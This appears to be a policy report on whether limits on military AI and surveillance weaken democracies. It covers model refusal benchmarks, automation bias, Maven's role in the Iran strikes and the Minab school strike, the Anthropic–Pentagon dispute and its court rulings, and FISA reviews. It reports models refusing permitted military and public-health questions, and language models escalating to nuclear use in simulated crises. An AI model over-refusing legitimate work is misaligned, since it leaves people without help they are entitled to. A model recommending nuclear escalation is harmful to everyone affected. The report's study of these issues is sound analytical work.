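Nobody has published success rates for these uses comparable to those for terminal guidance. In early 2025, CSIS wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. Bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets still caused problems. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, likewise wrote that such drones generally needed an operator to identify targets. A ban on autonomous weapons would have weakened Ukraine's military only slightly at that time.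 The military harm would grow as the technology improves, but would be smaller if the ban allowed missile defence.

### How often do models refuse military questions?

Refusals trained into language models are easier to measure than the effect of a weapons rule. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds AI models for the military, ran the most detailed test. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how 31 public models responded to 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI help.

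The researchers first searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". They then used a second AI model to classify each reply containing such a phrase as a refusal on safety grounds, an evasion or a lack of information. They counted blank replies separately because these probably came from filters outside the model being tested.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
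| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K2 Think | 22.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The median model answered 28.5% of the questions, and only three answered more than half. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 answered the largest share of any model tested, but MiniMax M2 answered just 8.7%. Public models from an autocracy can therefore be trained to refuse too, although we can't tell from this which versions the PLA uses.

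EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in these results because it sells an alternative to general-purpose models. It also asked the veterans for questions that a model might consider unsafe, so the percentages don't estimate how often models would refuse a soldier's ordinary requests. To its credit, the company published a poor result for one of its own products, the EdgeRunner 20B military model, which refused 96.7% of the questions.

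*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models apply military rules, found much lower refusal rates. The highest among its 20 models was 1.7%, or nine questions. GPT-5 Mini answered 94.3% of this test's questions correctly but refused 94.7% of EdgeRunner's. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of ARMOR's questions and 25.8% of EdgeRunner's. Refusal rates evidently depend heavily on the choice of questions.

The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to come on serious questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. These refusals could leave a soldier without help in applying the rules that protect civilians, making the soldier's decisions less accurate as well as slower. This is a good reason to train models to distinguish questions about the laws of war from requests to break them.

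Both tests show that refusals sometimes limit what users can do with a model, which supports the objection's first claim. But they don't show that a unit performs worse when its model refuses requests, because a soldier might rephrase the question, ask another model or look in a manual. The tests also used public models, and a government can buy specialised versions that behave differently.

### When people trust the machine too much

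Using AI without limits can also make an army less effective. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one should question it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a person or an AI system.

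People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and the adviser's claimed competence also mattered. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introduction to an AI tool could worsen their judgement, and a rule requiring proper training could strengthen a force.

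But the participants were members of the public who faced no danger and bore no responsibility for mistakes. The experiment shows when people defer to AI, though we would need other evidence to know how many wrong attacks would result.

Direct measurements of error in AI-assisted targeting are rare and old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven system on its own. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems, but they show how much accuracy can depend on the weather.

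In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers had checked a sample of several hundred people in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants, and found about 90% of the markings correct. After that check, its sources said, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name. The system had marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military disputed the account and denied using AI to identify terrorists.

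If the magazine's figures are right, they show how checking more names can multiply errors. A human team with the same 10% error rate that could check only 1,000 names would make 100 mistakes. Whether the faster system makes an army stronger depends on what the extra attacks achieve, which the error rate doesn't measure.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models in the role of national leaders by having each of five models play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

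Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games based on seven types of crisis. At each turn, a model chose from 30 options, ranging from concessions through conventional war and limited nuclear use to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

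At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war was rare, but no model gave in, and threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Relying on advice from a model that follows this pattern would be dangerous, even for a government that cared only about winning.

The simulations involve no real casualties, and models may respond as they would in a game or imitate fiction about nuclear war. The outcome also depends on the instructions and the options the designer provides. Payne's results therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. They are still a military reason to keep language models away from nuclear decisions, and there is no sign in them that a country would lose anything useful by doing so. They have little bearing on limits for drones or logistics software.

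### What AI did in Venezuela and Iran

The United States used advanced AI in two operations in early 2026. The first was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the raid through the data company Palantir. The report did not establish what the model did, and little else is public, so we can learn almost nothing about how much AI helped or how much a limit would have hindered the raid.

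More is known about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describing what the system did. Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to attack a target and suggested how, including which munitions to use.

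According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published the timings behind such claims, and a faster plan does not mean a faster attack if aircraft still have to reach the target.

AI also seems to have increased the scale of the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two descriptions may differ mainly in what they count as suggesting a target. Either way, we do not know how many targets officers would have found without Claude.

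On that first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible and that the strike was a war crime. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission blamed the United States for failing to update its intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military target. It found no evidence of military use.

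The Pentagon has its own inquiry, but had not published it by late October 2026, and no release appears to have followed. What we know of it comes from leaks, which give AI different degrees of responsibility:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They thought that a human mistake involving old data was more likely.
- In July, three sources told CNN that the targeting software had contained alerts to check old intelligence again. Officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
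- In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had named over-reliance on AI as one cause, together with poor intelligence and outdated images. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

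According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg's sources said Maven had recommended the school as a target because military records still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

The accounts agree that the records were out of date. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but entered the information in a system not connected to the main military database. The accounts differ on whether the software gave a warning. If CNN's sources are right, people ignored a working safeguard, whereas the September reports would mean that they trusted the software to make a check it was not built to make. Both could be true of different parts of the system.

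Officials have published no finding that AI caused the strike. Investigators reportedly consider over-reliance on AI a contributing cause, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. Even without AI, planners working from the same records could have chosen the same building.

The Minab strike still gives some evidence about limits, because a check was missing. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. A requirement to verify old intelligence would have slowed the process, but it could have saved the children's lives and avoided wasting two cruise missiles that hit nothing of military value.

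The delay need not have been long. If an analyst takes 15 minutes to compare a recent satellite image with the record for one target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in five hours. For fixed buildings, they could do much of this work before a war begins. Commercial images of Minab had shown brightly coloured walls and a football pitch by 2018. The same requirement would be a greater handicap against a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in five hours, or a commander who is expected to leave a building soon.

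We can't conclude from one terrible error, at Minab, that Maven made American targeting less accurate overall. That would require knowing how many of the first day's targets were wrong and how many would have been wrong with slower methods. Without that comparison, we also can't conclude from the number of targets struck that Maven made the campaign more effective.

### From this evidence to a war between major powers

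None of these studies compares two similar forces at war, one with a limit and one without. For terminal guidance, the Ukrainian success rates come closest because they cover two ways of using the same kind of drone. But a fivefold gain in successful attacks may not produce a fivefold gain in military power. Russia can spread out its vehicles or protect them better, and a hit on a truck matters less than a hit on an air-defence radar.

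The gain may also be temporary. Jamming made guidance valuable, but guidance gives the enemy a reason to improve its decoys and camouflage. CSIS notes that recognition models need constant updates with new battlefield data to remain accurate. In a longer war, updating models quickly could matter more than starting with fewer rules. A limit that delayed those updates might be a greater handicap than a limit on which targets the drones may choose.

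Iran could not threaten the United States as China could. In a war between the United States and China, each side would probably try to jam or destroy the other's satellites and communications, and to corrupt the data that the other's AI systems use. Broken links would make autonomous weapons more valuable, but false data would make them more dangerous to trust. False data would also make human checks more useful, if people still had reliable information of their own. We cannot tell from the operations of 2026 which effect would be larger.

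A war over Taiwan would also involve ships, aircraft and missiles over long distances, so the short-range drones behind the Ukrainian figures would matter less than they do on a land front, and missile defence would matter more. A faster attack could bring a quick victory or, because both sides would have nuclear weapons, convince the enemy that its nuclear forces were about to be destroyed.

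## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is the best-documented real case of an AI supplier refusing to provide something that a government at war wants. Test scores don't measure what happens after such a refusal. The dispute produced sworn statements, internal emails and two court rulings, so we can check much of what each side said.

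### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Most of what follows comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

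Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department accepted those terms and identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In January, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include language similar to "all lawful uses".

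On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but demanded that it accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

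Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran started on 28 February, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

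Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Negotiations continued the next day, when Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

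### The department's argument

A commander needs to know before an operation that a system will follow instructions. If the supplier has ruled out some uses, the commander also has to predict how the supplier will interpret its own terms in a situation nobody foresaw. Words such as "autonomous" have no agreed meaning, so honest people could easily disagree about them during a war.

Michael gave two examples. In the first, he said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. An officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for such a call. In the second, an Anthropic executive later asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify the operation as the January raid on Venezuela, according to Bot Mutiny's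 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

The department also objected on grounds of authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily remove a company's chief executive.

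Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts this more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a vital system while reserving control over lawful uses of it. This distinction has some merit, because a company that refuses after the army has come to depend on it has far more leverage than one that refuses at the start, when the government still has time to look elsewhere.

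The department denied wanting either of the excluded uses. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the exclusions ruled out little that the department planned to do, and its objection rests on borderline cases and on the principle that a supplier should not decide them.

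### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic had separate reasons for its two exclusions. On weapons, Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote in January that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations.

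The argument over surveillance was mainly about the law. Anthropic told the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law does not address. An agency may lawfully hold many scattered records about a person that reveal little until a model combines them, and a model can do this for millions of people at once. A promise to obey the law gives little protection if the law dates from a time when such work needed thousands of analysts. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information on Americans than its user intended.

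Better models would weaken the first argument, because a future Claude might be reliable enough to control a weapon. But it would also be better at surveillance, which would strengthen the second argument. Only a change in the law would remove the concern about surveillance.

Anthropic defended the exclusions partly on technical grounds, but it also said that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". An official could reasonably reply that the department can test a weapon's reliability itself and does not need a contract term to rule out unready systems.

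Anthropic had a stronger answer to the fear that it would switch Claude off during an operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The two exclusions existed only as written terms. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

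### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In the spring it won a temporary order from Lin in California but not from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court was reluctant to manage the department's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The later rulings on the merits split the same way.

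| | Lin's ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit's ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the US military code, which covers national security systems | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
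| The department's evidence | "Slim" | "Ample support" |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that a four-page memorandum by Michael contained the government's entire rationale. The memorandum warned of hidden "backdoors", but by August the government had retreated from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining rationale was a lack of trust, which it attributed partly to Anthropic's hostility in the press. Lin held that the Constitution bars the government from punishing a company for such criticism.

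She also noted that the government was still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which she saw as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She left the department free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, but not to impose these penalties.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from a broader definition of risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it to deny a function, even if the company has good reasons.

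The majority also replied to Anthropic's point about deployed models, saying that the department can't keep using an old version forever and that Anthropic shapes each new one through training. According to Lin's order, the department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it. This safeguard might miss a rare refusal, but it might do so with any company's model, so the danger doesn't set Anthropic apart from its replacements unless the department has some other reason to trust the replacements more.

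Both statutes require the department to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. One might have been to keep Claude out of weapons and domestic intelligence systems while using it elsewhere. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the department had considered. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use.

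The courts split partly because the statutes differed. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition of risk. But the courts also disagreed about why the department acted, and that question does not depend on either definition.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the statute does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress's own statements contradict the majority's dictionary-based reading.

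On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet. The exclusion under the 2018 act still stands, so the department and contractors working for it cannot use Claude. Lin's ruling also remains in effect, and other federal agencies may use Anthropic's models.

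### Did any mission fail?

No mission is publicly known to have failed because of the restrictions built into Claude. The D.C. Circuit wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from performing tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one such episode in detail. In 2025 Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

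Those refusals came from the model's training for the general public. They did not involve weapons or surveillance, and the agency was not using Claude Gov. But they show that a refusal can block legitimate government work, at least until the supplier corrects it.

The questioned military operation is weaker evidence of lost capability. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it. The military then used Claude in the Iran campaign while Anthropic's terms still contained both exclusions. Those terms evidently allowed a great deal of military work, including help with planning strikes.

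The exclusions may have done harm even though no failure is known. Failures in classified operations may never become public, and the department's argument concerned a future crisis. The department may also have avoided planning anything that the terms could forbid. But to show a handicap, it would need to name a useful operation that it dropped or delayed because of the exclusions, and it has not done so publicly.

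In its analysis of the designation, Lawfare, a national security law website, finds serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth did, but accepts that Claude raises real questions about a supplier's reliability. A general can sensibly want a second supplier without evidence that the first has ever failed him.

### How quickly replacements came

The department already had alternatives to Anthropic. It had awarded contracts to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Google and xAI in July, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic, and by May 2026 the department had agreements with eight companies.

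Even after the department signs an agreement for a new model, engineers have to connect it to military software, test it and adapt the instructions written for the old model before it can serve as a replacement. The six-month phase-out suggests that the department did not think it could replace Claude at once, even with several other suppliers available. No public comparison shows whether the replacements did the same work equally well.

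The new suppliers also have limits. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the agreement allowed all lawful purposes, and the published clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. The department can rewrite its own policy, so that clause limits it much less than Anthropic's exclusion did. In early March, OpenAI added a term against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

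In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave his own staff a similar account of who would decide. He said they might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt, a technology policy blog. The terms of most of the other agreements are not public.

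Replacing Anthropic also did not necessarily reduce the refusals trained into models. In EdgeRunner's test of military questions, the public version of GPT 5.2 refused far more often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Government versions may behave quite differently, but a company can agree to every lawful use in its contract and still deliver a model that refuses some of them.

Having several suppliers reduces the risk that a wrong refusal will block an urgent request. Suppose each of two models wrongly refuses 2% of urgent requests. If the refusals are unrelated, both models will refuse the same request only 0.04% of the time. The benefit is much smaller if both companies train their models to refuse the same kinds of request.

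### What removing Claude cost

The department does not appear to have published the cost of removing Claude. It would have to pay for new software connections, security tests and staff training, and performance could suffer during the change. Contractors would face similar costs for their military work. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the company's losses are a poor measure of the effect on military power.

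Even if the dispute did the military serious harm, most of that harm would come from the government's response to Anthropic's exclusions rather than from the exclusions themselves. The department had worked under those terms since it began using Claude, and could have continued while buying other models for the uses Anthropic ruled out. Instead, it chose to remove Claude from everything, including work that Anthropic was willing to support.

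The department could answer that the removal improved reliability, and that it was easier to act in 2026 than after years of deeper dependence. That may be true, but the same reasoning supports designing military systems so that officials can quickly replace any supplier's model, since a company can also go bankrupt, suffer a cyberattack or release a bad update.

### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

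Google had refused military work eight years earlier, and the government's response was milder. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video, and Google was one of its contractors. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew its contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

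The department let the contract lapse and continued the work with other companies. Maven later grew into the Palantir system that helped plan the strikes on Iran. Google's refusal did not stop the project. It may have delayed it, but there is no good public estimate of how long.

Google removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model.

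Google left a whole project, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep serving the military in all but two uses. Yet Anthropic received harsher treatment, perhaps because the department depended on Claude in 2026 far more than it had depended on Google in 2018. Both cases suggest that if competitors will do the work, one company's refusal hinders the military little in the long run and gives the public little protection against the use that the company rejects.

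### Should companies or elected governments decide?

Elected governments have the better claim to set general rules. Officials answer to voters and courts, and they may know classified facts that change whether an operation is justified. Companies also have commercial interests. An executive who can refuse to support domestic surveillance for good reasons could also refuse to help defend an ally because doing so might hurt sales in China.

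But a company that refuses certain work limits only its own product. It doesn't make a rule for the country, because the government can buy another product. The "elected authority" in this case was a cabinet secretary enforcing a policy he had written himself, and Congress had not voted to permit either of the excluded uses. When the Senate Armed Services Committee later took up the subject, its draft included limits on autonomous weapons. Elected representatives may therefore agree with part of what Anthropic wanted but prefer to write the rule themselves.

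A company's refusal comes closer to a veto when the government has fewer other suppliers. The department had agreements with eight companies, so Anthropic's decision left it with plenty of choice. If only one company could provide a vital capability, its terms would in effect become national policy, and the argument for letting Congress decide would be much stronger.

### If every leading developer refused

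A refusal by all the leading developers would constrain the department in a way that Anthropic's refusal alone did not. The effect would probably be gradual. If other developers' systems work as Claude Gov does, they cannot be switched off remotely once they are running on classified networks, so the department could keep using the models it has. It would fall behind as rivals adopted newer ones.

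A united refusal would hinder domestic mass surveillance more than autonomous weapons. Ukraine's guided drones do not rely on large language models, so much of the work on autonomous weapons could continue. Mass surveillance depends more on models that can read and connect huge amounts of text, though smaller companies or the government itself could still build cruder surveillance systems. The refusal would have little direct effect on power against a foreign army.

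The department could also try to compel the developers. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was never tested, and it is unclear whether that law could force a company to retrain a model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would allow the secretary to exclude companies that refuse, but excluding all of them would deprive the department of the technology it wanted.

Companies would struggle to sustain a united refusal, because the first to agree would win the contracts the others turned down. Within hours, OpenAI took up the opening Anthropic left. The September ruling gives companies a second reason to give in, since one that refuses can now lose its other military business. Companies could keep such a limit far more easily if a statute applied it to all of them, but elected government would then be making the decision.

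## What official reviews found about limits on surveillance

Limits on surveillance need a different test from limits on weapons because most surveillance limits protect a country's own residents. A rule that stops the FBI from reading an American's emails doesn't reduce the weapons available for a war with China, so anyone who calls the rule a handicap has to explain how it helps a rival.

A rule limiting surveillance could handicap a democracy by making a rival's agents harder to find. Spies, saboteurs and hackers may work inside the country or through its networks, where their messages mix with those of the people the rule protects. The rule could also reduce the data available for training AI. A state that records more of its residents' lives might build better AI systems or help its companies build them.

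Official reviews have mostly studied whether limits on surveillance cause investigators to miss terrorist threats. Missed threats are better documented for terrorism than for espionage, because an attack becomes public while a spy may never be noticed. But terrorist groups are not rival states, so even proof that limits caused investigators to miss threats would be only indirect evidence that they handicap democracies against autocracies.

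### The wall before September 2001

The 9/11 Commission gave the best-known official account of a limit that did harm. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 lets the government monitor suspected foreign agents in the United States under different rules from those for criminal wiretaps. Justice Department lawyers worried that prosecutors would use the law to get around the criminal rules. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures to control what intelligence investigators shared with prosecutors, and officials came to call the separation between the two groups "the wall".

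In its 2004 report, the commission found that officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost immediately. Agents came to believe they could share far less than the procedures allowed, even with FBI colleagues working on criminal cases.

In late August 2001, the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member, was probably in the United States. An analyst opened the search for him as an intelligence matter. She told an agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole that he could not take part because he was a criminal investigator. He protested in an email that "someday someone will die". The FBI assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Less than three weeks later, Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

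The commission concluded that the analyst was wrong about the rules and that the criminal investigator could have joined the search. It thought a bigger effort might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but only with luck as well as skill. The wall was only one of several failures. The CIA, for example, had known since early 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001.

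This case supports the objection's first two claims, because a limit kept experienced people out of an urgent search. But the harm came from what staff believed the rule said. A limit can therefore do more harm than its text suggests, especially if people expect to be punished for breaking it but not blamed for being too careful. In October 2001, Congress fixed the part that did the damage by removing most of the wall, and it kept the protection of requiring court orders for FISA surveillance of people in the United States.

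### Ending the bulk collection of phone records

The evidence on phone records supports the opposite conclusion. After 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' calls in bulk. These included the numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what people said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in January 2014 with access to classified files.

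The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

Two of the five members opposed the recommendation to end the programme. They argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, since records that show no link to anyone in the country can help investigators decide where to look next. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify keeping almost any database.

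Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and instead let the NSA request records linked to particular suspects from phone companies. The board later found that this smaller programme cost about $100 million over four years and twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019. The 2015 limit greatly reduced the data the NSA collected, and no one has shown that it weakened security by more than a little.

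### What happened when searching Americans' data became harder

The board has never been as sceptical about Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008. It lets agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. If an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search, without a warrant, its share of the data for an American's name, phone number or email address.

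For years the FBI often broke its own rules on these searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Constitution. An opinion released in 2023 described searches for people arrested during the protests of 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), an internal audit found that only 82% of a sample of searches from 2020 and early 2021 met the legal standard.

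The FBI began tightening the rules in 2019, when it changed its software to make users record a justification for each search for an American. In 2021 it changed the software again to exclude Section 702 data from searches unless the user asked for it. In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance and the Justice Department to audit every one. The act also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

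The table gives the yearly counts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Terms for Americans at the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
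| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

These figures count different terms, not people, so one person's name, phone number and two email addresses would count as four. They also include terms for American companies. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that the FBI's searches fell 94% from 2022 to 2025. The new act can't explain all of the drop, because the number of searches had already halved by 2023. The drop would look far larger if measured from 2021, mainly because one user ran huge batches of searches that year for possible victims of Russian hacking.

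The count for 2024 is also incomplete. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that FBI staff had been using a "filtering" tool to search the data without recording the searches. Goitein (2026), in testimony to Congress for the center, argued that the true number may be much higher. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025, so the 2025 count should be more reliable. It is still 87% below the count for 2023.

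### Did the FBI miss anything?

FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the Inspector General that agents may be skipping searches they should run. An agent has to write a justification, fill in a long form, get approval, and then answer questions from auditors in two offices. Some agents also expect to be punished for honest mistakes. Witnesses said that some users decide the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Their concern resembles what happened with the wall, when staff held back from work that the rules allowed.

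The evidence of actual harm is thin, however. The Inspector General called the witnesses' explanations anecdotal, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically analysed why the searches fell. The board warned that skipped searches "could lead to a failure to identify threats", but its public findings include no example of a threat that the FBI missed for this reason. A classified version contains more detail.

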